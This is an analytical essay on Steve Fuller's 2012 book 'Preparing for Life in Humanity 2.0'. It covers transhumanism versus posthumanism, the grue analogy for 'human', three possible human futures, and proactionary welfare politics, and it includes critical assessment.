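# Steve Fuller's Preparing for Life in Humanity 2.0 (2012)

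## The book and the one it follows

*Preparing for Life in Humanity 2.0* (2012) is a book of about 120 pages by Steve Fuller, a philosopher and sociologist at the University of Warwick. It is about a future in which belonging to *Homo sapiens* no longer determines who counts as human. Fuller asks in turn how philosophy, political economy, anthropology, ethics and education would have to change in such a world. The book continues his longer *Humanity 2.0: What It Means to Be Human Past, Present and Future* (2011), and readers need to know that book's argument to follow this one.

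### Fuller and social epistemology

Fuller, a New Yorker born in 1959, studied history and sociology at Columbia University and then history and philosophy of science at Cambridge and Pittsburgh, according to the London Interdisciplinary School's profile *Steve Fuller*. He founded the journal *Social Epistemology* in 1987, published a book of the same name the next year, and has held a chair in the subject at Warwick since 2011. He is also controversial. In 2005 he testified as an expert witness in the American court case *Kitzmiller v. Dover*, in favor of teaching intelligent design in schools. Francis Remedios, a Canadian scholar who has written a book on Fuller's work, recalls the case in a review of the 2011 book and explains that Fuller sees intelligent design as a view about the role of divine design in Western science (Remedios 2013). The judge held that intelligent design rests on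 theology and is not science. The case matters here because Fuller draws on theology throughout his account of what humans are.

Epistemology is the theory of knowledge, and philosophers have mostly treated knowledge as a relation between one mind and the world. In Serious Science's *Social Epistemology*, Fuller complains that philosophers asked what an individual ought to know, while historians and sociologists only described what groups believe. Hardly anyone, he says, asked what we ought to know collectively, given the world we want to build. Social epistemology is his research programme on how the pursuit of knowledge is, and ought to be, organised in society. Much of it concerns experts, the fairly small elite who produce the knowledge everyone else depends on, and how they answer to the rest of society.

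In *Two Kinds of Social Epistemology* (2013), the Danish philosopher Finn Collin reconstructs the reasoning, starting from the observation that thinking always happens in some material: brains and bodies, but also books, computers, instruments and organisations. Each of these helps thinking in some ways and hampers it in others, and finding out which takes empirical research. Those who do it find that the most important of these materials belong to groups, which makes epistemology a social subject. Fuller adds the aim of reforming the institutions that produce knowledge.

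Fuller's aim of reform separates him from the American philosopher Alvin Goldman, who also calls his own, different programme "social epistemology". Goldman compares the social epistemologist to a civil engineer, who can tell a client how a bridge will behave under stress. In his view, social epistemologists trace which practices lead which people to true beliefs, while judging which outcome is best belongs to ethics and politics. Collin doubts that this division can hold, because engineers can draw on physics but social epistemologists have no settled theory yet, and choosing where to look for one already involves judging what matters to society.

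Collin lists the body among the materials in which thinking happens, so redesigning it changes the knower and the part the knower can play in society. Remedios makes this connection, and Remedios and Dusek (2018), in *Knowing humanity in the social world*, describe Humanity 2.0 as Fuller's extended sense of the knower.

Fuller makes the link through science. In the first chapter of the 2012 book, he sets social epistemology against what he calls the Stanford School, a group of scholars around the philosophers Ian Hacking and Nancy Cartwright. They were sceptical about laws of nature, saw the sciences as many practices with no underlying unity, and disliked judging scientists by any standard but the scientists' own. Fuller believes that confidence in a unified science and confidence in the special standing of humans rose and fell together, and he wants to restore both.

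### Transhumanism, posthumanism and the version numbers

Transhumanism is the view that humans should use technology to extend their powers beyond their natural limits. In his 2013 essay *The Fork on the Road for Homo Futura*, Fuller defines it as the view that the most distinctly human qualities are worth projecting indefinitely, even if that means radically altering our material nature. He uses "posthumanism" for the view that humans are one species among many, with no special standing.

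Fuller treats transhumanism and posthumanism as rivals, though people often use the words as if they named an earlier and a later stage of one process. In a 2011 talk, summarised in Virtual Futures' *Who will recognise Humanity 2.0*, he traced posthumanism to a Darwinian outlook that respects life in general but gives no weight to whatever sets humans apart. Fuller (2016) puts the choice most briefly in a conference abstract, *Is the Future ‘Human’, ‘Posthuman’ or ‘Transhuman’*, which asks whether to extend the human as far as possible or to resituate it as one life-form among many in a common environment.

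In *The metaphysical standing of the human* (2019), Fuller later traced the dispute between posthumanism and transhumanism to the 1930s. The philosopher Edmund Husserl worried that mathematical science describes a universe of which finite animals can experience only a sliver, while his student Alexandre Koyré thought the same mathematics gave humans a way out of their animal limits. Fuller sees posthumanism as growing out of Husserl's attitude and transhumanism out of Koyré's. His account is partisan, and it places transhumanism firmly in continuity with older ideas of the human. Transhumanists themselves are less consistent. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, they often claim the Enlightenment as their heritage while also promising a radical break from human history.

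The version numbers come from software. Humanity 1.0 is the present condition, in which membership in Homo sapiens determines who counts as human. Fuller called it a "taken for granted normative starting point" in a teleconference, according to *Humanity 2.0*, Progress Educational Trust's review of the 2011 book. Humanity 2.0 is his name for a condition in which Homo sapiens is no longer the default standard for being human.

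It is not entirely clear how much the label "Humanity 2.0" covers. Fuller told the Virtual Futures audience that the posthumanist picture contains no Humanity 2.0, only "post-humanity". But the reviewer for Progress Educational Trust found two futures in the 2011 book, one in which people upload their minds into silicon and another in which they value all life equally, and one of the three directions in which Fuller projects the human in the 2012 book is "ecological". The 2012 book better fits the wider sense of the label, which covers any future where the species is no longer the default, though the narrower sense, which excludes the posthumanist future, shows which outcome Fuller hopes for.

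### Humanity as resistance to natural selection

The 2011 book begins from a split in how people see themselves. According to biology they are animals, but according to religion and its secular successors they can rise above nature. Remedios's examples of the two extremes are the philosopher Peter Singer, who argues for animal liberation, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects "spiritual machines".

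For Fuller, humanity is something people do together. It is organised resistance to natural selection, carried out mainly through Christianity, the university and the state. He thinks projects on that scale let humans control the effects of selection, or even reverse them. State redistribution of wealth is essential to the idea, and Fuller cites Durkheim, Marx and Weber, the founders of sociology, to argue that the social sciences were about this from the start.

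The 2013 essay gives a concrete version of the idea, which Fuller takes from the Victorian biologist Thomas Henry Huxley. Huxley thought that modern law and medicine both counteract natural selection, since law has moved beyond an eye for an eye and medicine does more than help people cope with what happens to them. His grandson Julian Huxley, who coined the word "transhumanism", went further and argued that humans have a duty to direct evolution because they are the only species able to understand it as a whole.

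Fuller thinks humans are capable of this for a theological reason. He credits the medieval theologian John Duns Scotus with starting the project, because Scotus held that words such as "wise" or "powerful" mean the same when applied to God and to humans. The difference is then one of degree, rather than one of kind as Thomas Aquinas held. If Scotus is right, a scientist who engineers life takes part in God's mind without trespassing. Fuller therefore regards Darwinism as a greater threat than Christianity or Islam to the idea that being human carries a special moral weight.

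In a 2012 article about the book, Fuller lists five developments that now unsettle the project: the place of digital technology in everyday life and in how people understand themselves; biotechnology that aims to extend the human condition; ecological consciousness, much of it driven by fear of a global catastrophe; a growing awareness of how similar humans are to other animals; and a shift of human sympathy towards animals and even androids, at a time when health budgets are under great strain. Biotechnology suggests that humans could become more than they are, whereas ecology and the kinship with animals suggest that they were never so special.

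The argument depends on the step from the elder Huxley to the younger. If humanity is an achievement, Homo sapiens has only been its vehicle so far, and a better one might come along. But law and medicine mostly protect people as they are. Someone can fully support courts, hospitals and the welfare state and still see no reason to redesign the people they serve. To get from protecting people to redesigning them, Fuller must also claim that a set of capacities deserves protection, whatever body has them. His main support for this claim is the likeness between human and divine minds.

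Reviewers criticised Fuller most on this point. Remedios, who is mostly an admirer, objects that Abrahamic belief (the belief in one creator God that Jews, Christians and Muslims share) does not motivate many Western scientists, and that scientists in China and India did not grow up as Christians. He also suspects that much of the public sides with Aquinas. The reviewer of *Humanity 2.0* in Times Higher Education (2012) was harsher, calling Fuller's picture of science idealistic and oversimplified and complaining that he considers only techno-scientific progress. In an interview with the University of Liverpool, Fuller defends his view on historical grounds, arguing that only belief in such a God could have moved people to defy common sense and authority and try to understand the entire universe. He may be right about the seventeenth century, but that wouldn't mean anyone needs the belief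 now, and Remedios's examples suggest that many scientists work without it.

### Converging technologies

Virtual Futures traces Fuller's interest in transhumanism to a European Union project on the politics of "converging technologies", in which he was the British partner from 2006 to 2009. The term refers to a science policy agenda that combines nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, partly to improve human performance.

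Its founding document is *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (Bainbridge and Roco, 2002), a report for the US National Science Foundation. Bainbridge and Roco argued that a concentrated effort in the early twenty-first century could unify the sciences on the basis of the unity of nature. They expected a "tremendous improvement" in human abilities, the nation's productivity and the quality of life, provided that the effort paid proper attention to ethics and society's needs. One can see why this appealed to Fuller, since a government body was proposing to fund the unified science that the Stanford School had given up on, with human enhancement as one of its purposes.

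Fuller devotes a chapter of the 2011 book, "A Policy Blueprint for Humanity 2.0", to the agenda. Part of the attraction is fiscal. As Progress Educational Trust reports the argument, people who stay healthy for longer can retire later, which would ease some of the strain on the welfare state. The report and the European project show that governments took an interest and paid for research, but not that the four fields were in fact merging or that a merger would produce enhanced humans. Remedios also makes the second point, saying that even with these technologies there is no straight line from humanity to transhumanism.

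### The second book

Palgrave Macmillan released *Preparing for Life in Humanity 2.0* in hardback in October 2012 and in paperback in January 2013. The publisher's citation gives 2013, which is why both years are in use. The book belongs to Palgrave Pivot, a series for works longer than a journal article but shorter than a standard monograph, and it has less than half as many pages as its predecessor.

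The book has an introduction, four chapters and an epilogue, and the chapters and epilogue all have titles of the form "Philosophy for Humanity 2.0". In the philosophy chapter, Fuller asks which of the possible future humanities would claim today's humans as their ancestors, and whether such different beings could live in the same world. In the political economy chapter, he asks what becomes of human dignity and the welfare state once the conditions that supported the old idea of dignity no longer hold. The anthropology chapter is about the choice between posthumanism, in which humans are one species among many, and transhumanism, in which they are a passing form that technology will extend. In the ethics chapter, he asks how far innovators may go into morally unsettled territory, which he calls moral entrepreneurship. The epilogue, subtitled "A Focus on the Brain", is about what a general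 education should contain for people facing these changes.

This list shows how Fuller's task has changed since *Humanity 2.0*. The 2011 book has chapters on biology and ideology, the social sciences, converging technologies and theology, and closes with one on suffering. Most of it diagnoses what humanity has been and what now threatens it. In the 2012 book, Fuller organises the material by academic field and asks what each field should do next. Theology no longer has its own chapter, but it is still part of his argument. Within the first few pages of the philosophy chapter, he explains the success of physics by drawing on Nicolas Malebranche, a seventeenth-century priest who held that humans can think some of God's own thoughts.

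The publisher's description goes further, calling this the first book to consider seriously how a trans- or posthuman condition would change people's sense of themselves, way of life, beliefs and ambitions. Taken literally, that is false. Francis Fukuyama's *Our Posthuman Future* had argued ten years earlier that biotechnology could undermine the shared human nature on which liberal democracy rests, and Braden Allenby and Daniel Sarewitz covered many of the same topics in *The Techno-Human Condition* in 2011. Fuller's own first chapter cites 1991 work by Donna Haraway as an example of a posthumanist approach, and his *Humanity 2.0* (2011) had already considered the matter seriously. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that few writers had gone through the established fields of learning one at a time and asked how each would have to change.

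The 2012 book is the second of three. *Steve Fuller on Transhumanism and the Proactionary Imperative* (2017) treats them as a trilogy. It consists of the notes to an interview by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a transhumanist think tank with which Fuller is affiliated. In the third book, *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014), Fuller and Veronika Lipinska turn his scattered remarks on risk and welfare into a political programme.

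## Three possible futures for the human, and an education for choosing between them

The book's opening chapter, on philosophy, reworks *The art of being human* (Fuller, 2012), a journal article of about ten pages for philosophers of science. The chapter's first sections repeat the article almost word for word. Fuller begins with a claim about what science is for and ends with a plan for a university curriculum.

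### Science as the human project

Fuller argues that since the Middle Ages people have seen unifying all knowledge as the special task of their species, in either religious or secular terms. His opponents in the Stanford School gave up on that unity. They drew on Thomas Kuhn, the historian who described science as a succession of paradigms, and replaced physics with biology as the model science. In 1996 Peter Galison and David Stump edited the group's landmark volume, *The Disunity of Science*, which included allies closer to posthumanism, such as Donna Haraway and the French sociologist Bruno Latour. Fuller says the result was a consensus that science is whatever recognised scientists do, and that these scientists need not be people, provided that other recognised scientists accept them as producers of reliable knowledge.

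Fuller finds these opponents useful because they agree with him about which ideas belong together: the unity of science, determinism, physics as the model and the central place of humans. They reject all the ideas he wants to revive. But both sides could be wrong that the ideas belong together. Someone can believe in universal physical laws and also think that humans are an unremarkable species on a small planet, as many physicists seem to.

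Fuller's positive argument is that science has always assumed that humans can understand nature. Scientists gradually stopped describing nature as if it were a person, but they kept this assumption, and it has proved fruitful. A Darwinian might say that curiosity about the cosmos is a by-product of traits that once helped people survive. Fuller doubts this, because studying the whole universe has little survival value and the same habit of mind produced nuclear physics, which could wipe out the species. He prefers the older explanation that human minds overlap with God's. But the danger from nuclear physics doesn't seem to count against the Darwinian explanation, since a by-product doesn't have to be good for anyone. Fuller's case is stronger when he asks why mathematically elegant theories succeed so often in physics, although physicists have rejected many elegant theories too.

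The chapter then turns to "modality", the part of metaphysics that deals with what must be so and what could have been otherwise. For a Newtonian, the laws of motion are necessary, and the conditions in which bodies start out are contingent. Fuller takes from Max Weber the idea that people express who they are through contingent things. For example, everyone with a biological body dies, but people argue fiercely about abortion and euthanasia because how a life begins or ends matters to them.

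Fuller leans towards calling the human body contingent. He draws support from Karl Popper, who thought of knowledge as something that exists outside anyone's head. Popper's example was the last library left standing after a nuclear war, which thinking beings of any origin could use to build a civilisation. Fuller likes this view because he regards science as humanity's distinguishing feature, and Popper does not tie science to our present biology. But if Weber is right that people find their identity in contingent things, a contingent body could still matter enormously to being human.

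### Green, grue and human

Fuller moves from science to the future of the human using a puzzle that the American philosopher Nelson Goodman published in 1955. An emerald is "grue" if someone first examines it before a chosen date, say 1 January 2050, and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. (Fuller uses a simpler version, in which a grue thing is green until the date and blue from then on.) Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But an emerald that a miner digs up in 2051 should be green according to the first statement and blue according to the second.

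The puzzle is to explain why nobody expects the blue emerald. Goodman answered that "green" is more entrenched, meaning that people have relied on it in many past predictions. Fuller dismisses this as a way of saying "if it ain't broke, don't fix it". He points out that in the history of science the strange predicate has sometimes turned out to be the better one, and people then had to revise their understanding of the past as well as their expectations. Newton, for example, not only added to Aristotle's physics but showed that Aristotle had misunderstood what he was talking about. Fuller even defines science as organised inquiry that regularly reproduces Goodman's riddle, though he concedes that most invented predicates predict nothing and that finding one that does takes skill.

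He then treats "human" in the same way. Until now, all the beings who reason, reflect and do science have had the bodies of *Homo sapiens*. If we base our projection on the body, future humans are our biological descendants, even if natural selection has by then stopped favouring the mental powers we prize. If we base it on those mental powers, future humans are any beings that have them, whether made of carbon or silicon. If the second projection is right, the experience of living in a human body was never essential to being human.

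Fuller cites an online debate that *The Economist* held in 2010 on the greatest technological advance of the twentieth century as a sign that the meaning of "human" is already shifting. The contenders were the computer, which extends human reasoning, and artificial fertiliser, which increases the number of human lives and improves their quality. The computer won by three to one. This is thin evidence, since people can vote for the computer as an invention without wanting to become one.

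The analogy with emeralds has a more serious weakness. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but not every human so far has both the body and the mental powers. Newborn babies, and many people with advanced dementia or profound intellectual disabilities, have human parents and human bodies but cannot reflect on anything much. The two ways of defining "human" therefore already give different answers, and the definition based on mental powers already puts these people's standing in doubt. Fuller could reply that it is enough to belong to a kind of being that normally has such powers, but then he is relying on membership of a species, which he wanted to leave behind.

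No observation could show whether an uploaded mind is human, whereas an emerald dug up in 2051 will turn out to be one colour or the other. People who disagree about this might agree on every fact about how the machine works. Goodman's puzzle helps Fuller show that past usage doesn't settle the matter, but it gives no reason to prefer minds to bodies.

### The ecological, biomedical and cybernetic futures

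Fuller chooses Peter Singer to represent the biological projection because Singer lowered the threshold for moral concern from rational agency, which Fuller regards as uniquely human, to the avoidance of pain, which every animal with a nervous system shares. He chooses Ray Kurzweil to represent the other because Kurzweil sees death as a technological shortcoming that people can fix. Fuller calls the interests behind Singer's future "ecological" and those behind Kurzweil's "cybernetic".

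Singer is an odd choice to represent the ecological future, because a standard based on pain ignores ancestry. It includes pigs, and it would exclude a remote descendant of ours that had lost the ability to suffer. Singer is also concerned with individual animals, not with species or ecosystems for their own sake. But like the ecological future, he gives human reason no privileged place. Fuller has combined two ideas, the survival of a biological line and the levelling of moral standing between species, and a person could easily hold one without the other.

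The biomedical future falls between Singer's and Kurzweil's. Fuller identifies it with eugenics, the programme of improving a population by influencing heredity. He says its advocates, from the Victorian scientist Francis Galton to Julian Huxley, wanted to preserve and extend humanity's mental traits without leaving the biological body. He thinks research programmes in converging technologies have since rebranded eugenics, so that what its advocates once called "negative" eugenics is now "therapy" and "positive" eugenics is "enhancement". He also stresses its religious roots. Many leading eugenicists were nonconformist Christians, and Fuller reads their programme as extending the biblical duty to look after the Earth from farming to raising people. An early offshoot was called "puericulture", the cultivation of children.

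Fuller asks readers to take eugenics at face value, apart from the "political excesses" that came of it. In his 2013 essay, he mentions that Huxley helped several biologists who had worked in Nazi Germany avoid charges at the Nuremberg trials, but he interprets Huxley's eugenics as a wish to experiment with untapped human potential, not as racial prejudice. Utopia or Dystopia's blog post *Was Nazi Evil Unique?*, which quotes the 2011 book, objects that Fuller's rehabilitation of eugenics would turn the Nazis from the personification of evil into forerunners of transhumanist politics.

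That is the harshest reading, and one can describe what eugenicists believed without excusing what they did. Still, the idea is hard to separate from its politics. Huxley wanted humanity to direct its own evolution, which requires someone to have the power to influence, over generations, who has children and which children they have. If parents decide for their own families, coercion is less of a worry, but then nobody is directing evolution.

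In the anthropology chapter, Fuller uses two categories, posthumanism and transhumanism, instead of three futures. The ecological future falls under posthumanism because nobody in it steers evolution. Transhumanism has to cover the other two futures, which are hard to reconcile.

In the 2013 essay, Fuller explains the tension by imagining that people in 1900 understood genetics. An investor in transport could then have backed either a genetically improved horse or the motor car. The horse had known strengths, and society knew how to deal with its manure. The car demanded a new way of life but had far more room to improve. Fuller compares Huxley to the investor who backs the better horse, and those who want to move minds into silicon to Henry Ford. Like Ford's customers, they care about reaching their destination, whatever carries them there.

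Swapping a horse for a car is a good picture of the choice, but it assumes an answer to the hardest question, which is whether a person survives the transfer of their mind to a computer. Someone who changes vehicles is still the same person at the end of the journey. Philosophers dispute whether that is true of someone whose mind is transferred, since the result may be only a copy of them.

Fuller thinks that people have begun to choose anyway. Both the article and the essay point to the hours people spend online, and the article suggests that many are leaving their biological bodies intellectually, if not physically. But time is a poor measure of what people value. They spend a third of their lives asleep and many hours commuting, and someone who plays a game through an avatar still stops to eat.

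### Would Newton recognise them?

Fuller proposes a thought experiment to compare the three futures. If we say that Newton or Goethe exemplifies what it is to be human, we should be able to imagine him accepting us in turn as his intellectual offspring. We can ask the same question about our successors, and consider whether Newton would see an enhanced human, or a mind running on silicon, as a descendant who had carried on the spirit of his work.

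According to Virtual Futures, Fuller had already asked in his 2011 talk whether future beings would have any kinship with us. The question matters, he said, because the belief that Archimedes or Newton would approve of what scientists do now has helped to make science legitimate. People took risks and made sacrifices for research that did not benefit them in their lifetimes because they believed it would raise humanity up. If the beneficiaries have no kinship with the people who made the sacrifices, that justification starts to fail.

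If the exemplar recoils from all three futures, Fuller sees three ways to respond. We could give up the exemplar and look for an ancestor who suits us better. We could accept that there are now two species of humanity with a common ancestor. Or we could stop using the word "humanity" for what we are doing. None of these is a reason to abandon a future that Newton would hate, since his disapproval would at most mean that our successors lose the name "humanity" or a hero.

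Whoever applies the test can also easily steer its result by choosing which figures to consult. In the 2011 talk, as Virtual Futures reports it, Fuller put Darwin among the great figures whose recognition counts, then remarked that Darwin was very reluctant to support eugenics or vivisection. The biomedical future may well fail if Darwin is the judge, though it would pass easily with Galton. Fuller's examples are mostly men famous for science, which favours futures in which science flourishes, and a list headed by Francis of Assisi would give quite different results.

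Even with one exemplar, the answer depends on which of his traits matter. Newton was a mathematician who wanted to understand the whole universe, and also a Christian who spent years studying biblical prophecy. A tireless silicon physicist might delight him as a mathematician but horrify him as a Christian. Fuller says we should judge whether the successors have captured the "essence" of the exemplar's project, but if we already knew what was essential about Newton, we would not need to ask him.

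So we cannot use the test to choose between the futures. It may still be somewhat useful in an argument, because people who claim that an enhanced or uploaded being would be "one of us" have to say which of us they mean, and in what respect.

Fuller's version in the book, in which the successors pick their ancestors, is an easier test to pass. People today readily accept that they descend from apes without supposing that the apes would have approved of them or shared a project with them. Successors might likewise acknowledge us as a matter of natural history, and their designers might even design them to respect us. Neither would show that they had continued anything we value.

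Fuller's other question in the chapter is whether such different beings could share a world. It is more practical, because they would have to live with one another whatever they called themselves, and answering it doesn't require a guess about Newton.

### An education for choosing

Perhaps upbringing, rather than the body, makes someone human. Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Who are ‘You’ in the Future of Humanity?* describes humanity as something people transition into, and education as the way anyone can become human. The essay calls the opposite view, that to be human is to be born *Homo sapiens*, "cishumanity". In his 2019 article, Fuller uses the related word "cishuman" and suggests that being human need not mean being *Homo sapiens*.

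Fuller says that market forces currently guide the development of the three futures. In the talk reported by Virtual Futures, he called this a "bio-liberal" world, in which everyone makes their own choices and there is no shared idea of what humanity should work towards. He wants a curriculum in general philosophy of science that would prepare people to make an educated choice between the futures.

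The model comes from the German idealists, who shaped the new universities of the early nineteenth century. They gave philosophy the job of explaining what made each discipline a science and how the disciplines fitted together. Students learned enough about each discipline to form their own synthesis, which Fuller calls a "science of oneself". By this standard Goethe was a greater human being than Newton, because he had worked harder at such a synthesis. The idealists' successors tried to reconcile the sciences of nature with those of the human spirit, whereas Fuller's students would have to reconcile ecological, biomedical and cybernetic interests.

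Fuller gives the university a second duty, to stop knowledge from becoming private property. The Prussian reformer Wilhelm von Humboldt required professors to bring their research into their teaching. Fuller takes this to mean that anyone can, in principle, learn what someone else has learned. He even defends William Whewell, the Cambridge scholar who insisted that science needed trained scientists. Whewell's policy shut out mechanics and inventors at the time, but it also meant that knowledge no longer depended on the right contacts or a private flash of genius.

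Besides patents, Fuller sees another threat to this ideal, which he calls "epistemic rent". If only a certain kind of person can know something, everyone else has to hire that person to find it out. He suggests that a trained linguist may know an indigenous language better than an assimilated person of indigenous descent, and that some specially trained men might represent a woman's perspective better than women do. He would rather have research subjects who can keep a critical distance from the topic than ones chosen for who they are.

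One of Fuller's own examples counts against this. He rightly criticizes medical studies that use only men and then draw conclusions about everybody. But a man can't stand in for a woman in a drug trial, however well trained he is, because the researchers need to know what the drug does in her body. Some knowledge therefore depends on who, or what, takes part, which is awkward for Fuller because he is trying to loosen the link between humanity and the body.

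The two duties support each other, because people can't make an educated judgement about enhancement if the companies selling it own the relevant knowledge. But Fuller doesn't explain how education would lead to a decision. Most people will never take a course in the philosophy of science, and those who do may still buy whatever enhancements they can afford. He comes closest to describing a procedure when he praises John Stuart Mill, who wanted votes to be public so that people could learn from one another's reasoning, and the Delphi method, which turns a group decision into repeated rounds so that the participants can learn as they go. Both are ways for a group to think well together, but neither includes a way to deal with members who still disagree at the end.

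### The brain in general education

The best public guide to the book's epilogue on the brain is *The Brain in the West* (Fuller, 2012), a syllabus for a ten-week university course that Fuller says the book elaborates on and puts in context. The course tells the history of Western thought through the brain. Students begin with Descartes, who was fixated on the pineal gland at the base of the brain, then study the eighteenth-century mystic Emanuel Swedenborg, who was interested in the cortex, and Freud. They learn how people came to think of the brain as the meeting point of our animal and divine natures, and how science kept this reverence for the brain even as it became increasingly atheistic. Later weeks cover the dispute over whether the brain works as separate modules or as a whole, H. G. Wells's idea of a "world brain", and the effects of mass media on people's minds.

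The course ends by covering attempts to control brains, from religious conversion and propaganda to neuromarketing, in which companies use brain scans to study customers. Each student must watch at least one of five films about such control, including *A Clockwork Orange* and *Inception*, and write either a critique or a dramatic script in response.

Fuller (2014), in *Neuroscience, Neurohistory, and the History of Science*, draws a distinction that helps to explain why he chose the brain. One tradition regards it as a governor, the executive centre that controls the body, and another as a transducer, an interface between the organism and reality at large. Fuller sympathises with the second, which has theological origins and aimed to bring people into tune with God, partly by extending the nervous system with technology. A similar idea already appears in the syllabus, where one week covers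 the brain as a "translation device" between mind and body and between one mind and another. The transducer view also suits a transhumanist well, because it is easier to imagine extending or replacing an interface than a governor.

This makes the brain a less neutral subject than it might seem. The reading list in Fuller's syllabus includes critics of digital life, such as the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. But Singer isn't on it, and none of the ten weeks deals with ecology or with what humans share with other animals. A student would be well prepared to argue about the biomedical and cybernetic futures, but would have to find the case for the ecological one elsewhere.

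## Welfare and politics when people take risks with their own nature

In the book's second chapter, "Political Economy for Humanity 2.0", Fuller compares the political and economic conditions of Humanity 1.0 with those of Humanity 2.0. He finds that the new conditions destabilise the traditional idea of human dignity, which holds that every person has the same worth simply for being human. Much of the case for universal rights and the welfare state depends on that idea.

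In *Transhumanism and the future of capitalism*, Fuller (2017) later explained one source of the pressure. Early capitalist law separated persons from property, so that people could sell their goods and services but not their freedom to do so. Marx complained that employers treated workers as property in practice, and welfare legislation has since limited how far they can do this. Liberals and socialists both assumed that humans are roughly equal by nature, in that each person has about the same mix of strengths and weaknesses, though not the same abilities. This makes a fair division of labour possible. Transhumanists want "morphological freedom", the freedom to be what one wants as well as to do what one wants. If some people use it to shed their weaknesses, the assumption of equality fails, and Fuller concedes that this could amplify the injustices of capitalism.

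In his 2012 article on Humanity 2.0 and welfare policy, Fuller describes a related shift in the standard for a just liberal society, from the "potential" to the "virtual". Under the older standard, a government considers what a child could grow up to do with decent food, schooling and medicine, and tries to remove the obstacles. The newer standard is vaguer, but the 2017 essay makes it somewhat more concrete. People may come to invest money and energy in online selves that mean more to them than their physical lives, and treat the body as a platform for launching them. The people running a health service would then have to decide whether looking after bodies was still their main job.

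Dignity may not have to suffer when people take risks with their own nature. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights grants it to everyone at birth, including people whose disabilities leave them far from Fuller's rough equality. Political support for dignity is more fragile, because people may be less willing to pay for one another's security once some of them no longer need it.

### The precautionary and proactionary principles

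The precautionary principle is the policy rule of putting harm avoidance first when an innovation's effects are uncertain. In *The Proactionary Principle*, a *Guardian* essay reprinted by the Breakthrough Institute, Fuller traces the rule to early nineteenth-century German forestry, in which each generation was supposed to leave the next a comparable supply of wood. The European Union now relies on it in health and environmental law, and Fuller blames it for slowing down genetically modified crops.

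The proactionary principle opposes the precautionary principle by treating risk as an opportunity and favouring experiment. The transhumanist philosopher Max More proposed it in 2004, after President George W. Bush's bioethics council called on scientists to lower their ambitions for enhancing people. In *Towards a Proactionary Welfare State*, Fuller (2014) adopts the principle and pictures humanity as a seasoned gambler who keeps raising the stakes, keeps losses bearable and looks for clues about how to bet next time.

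Fuller makes several arguments against precaution. He finds the foresters' rule patronising because it assumes that our children will want the same resources we had, whereas most innovation has come from people who thought their resources inadequate. He also says that if a scientific model predicts the end of the world in 50 years, scientists will have dropped the model within 25. He may be right, but the next model might predict something worse, and doubt about a forecast is no reason to expect a good outcome.

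Fuller's argument about learning is better. In the Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, an interview about *The Proactionary Imperative*, he says that no amount of laboratory work, simulation or clinical trials can replace what people learn by intervening in the real world, especially when an innovation combines several technologies. Drug regulators accept part of this, since they keep monitoring medicines after approving them, but they also require companies to run trials first.

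Fuller would make the proactionary principle the general rule and keep precaution as a side constraint, so that anyone who wants to stop an experiment has to justify stopping it. He considers this roughly the reverse of current European law. The change matters most where the evidence is poor, because whoever has the burden of proof then tends to lose.

Those who gain from acting early are often not the ones who suffer if it goes wrong. Holbrook and Briggle's *Knowing and acting* (2013) gives the example of fossil fuels, where companies benefit from higher production without bearing all the harm from contamination, while people worried about their water would do better to wait. Fuller's gambler is a single player who takes both the gains and the losses, but in a real society one group can place the bet and another can bear the loss. Fuller therefore needs some way to make those who gain compensate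 those who lose.

### Turning left and right into up and down

In *The Future of Ideological Conflict*, Fuller (2012) suggests that attitudes to risk will replace the political division between left and right. Those terms come from the seating of the French National Assembly after 1789, where supporters of king and church sat to the president's right and their opponents to the left. Fuller starts from the split on the right between traditionalists and libertarians, and the split on the left between communitarians, who put the shared life of a community first, and technocrats, who trust experts to improve society from above.

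Fuller expects traditionalists to join communitarians in a precautionary camp, and libertarians to join technocrats in a proactionary one. He describes this as turning the political axis by 90 degrees, with the precautionary camp grounded in the earth and the proactionary camp looking to the heavens. The precautionary camp wants a "sustainable" humanity, which means fewer people who each have less effect on the planet. The proactionary camp would let the population grow indefinitely and regards each life as an experiment.

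In the Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part One*, Fuller calls the camps "down-wingers" and "up-wingers", terms from the futurist FM-2030, and gives Pope Francis's environmentalism as an early sign of the change. He admits that the upward alliance does not yet have good electoral prospects, because rich libertarians in Silicon Valley are moving beyond the reach of states and the technocrats still depend on trade unions and on groups that claim to speak for the poor.

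David and Meredith reviewed the 2014 book for the journal *Sociology* in *Review of Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska The Proactionary Imperative*, and they doubt that the division is new. Romantic socialists were already at odds with the technocratic Fabians, the British reformers who wanted experts to bring in socialism gradually, and Whigs and Tories differed in similar ways in the nineteenth century. David and Meredith also argue that technology would have to abolish scarcity before it could end the split between left and right, because people will argue about who gets what as long as there isn't enough for everyone.

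Emilie Whitaker's *Beyond Black and Green* describes exploratory work that she and Fuller did with more than 75 children at an event about science and technology. They held group conversations and asked the children to write postcards from the future. Most of the themes were "green", Fuller's colour for the downward camp, but the children did not fit the category well. Three fifteen-year-old girls who worried about climate change wanted to use synthetic biology to repair the planet, and saw no reason to set technology against nature. One boy, who had learned about enhancement from a video game, predicted that being normal would become taboo and that only rich people would benefit. Fuller had assumed that a younger generation would take the new axis for granted, but these children didn't. These are early impressions from one event, where the children had already heard talks on science.

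The boy's worry is a left-wing one, and it would divide up-wingers too. A libertarian and a technocrat might both want gene therapy to be legal but disagree about whether taxpayers should buy it for people who can't afford it.

### Welfare State 2.0

Fuller sides with the state in that argument, though he has described the welfare state in two different ways. In the 2012 column, he describes an old ideal in which people have as many children as they like and the state assures those children a secure existence. He says both new camps dismiss this as a fantasy that came true only in Northern Europe for a few decades. But in the Breakthrough interviews, he claims that welfare states were always more proactionary than precautionary. He says they taxed, nationalised and coerced to prepare people for the future, and that the "safety net" was mostly good public relations after the Second World War.

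The two accounts fit together if Fuller is rejecting the promise of security but keeping the powers of government. His history is one-sided, though. Compulsory schooling looks like an investment in people's abilities, but pensions and unemployment insurance have always protected people. Protection can also encourage risk-taking, because people are more willing to start a business when failure won't ruin them.

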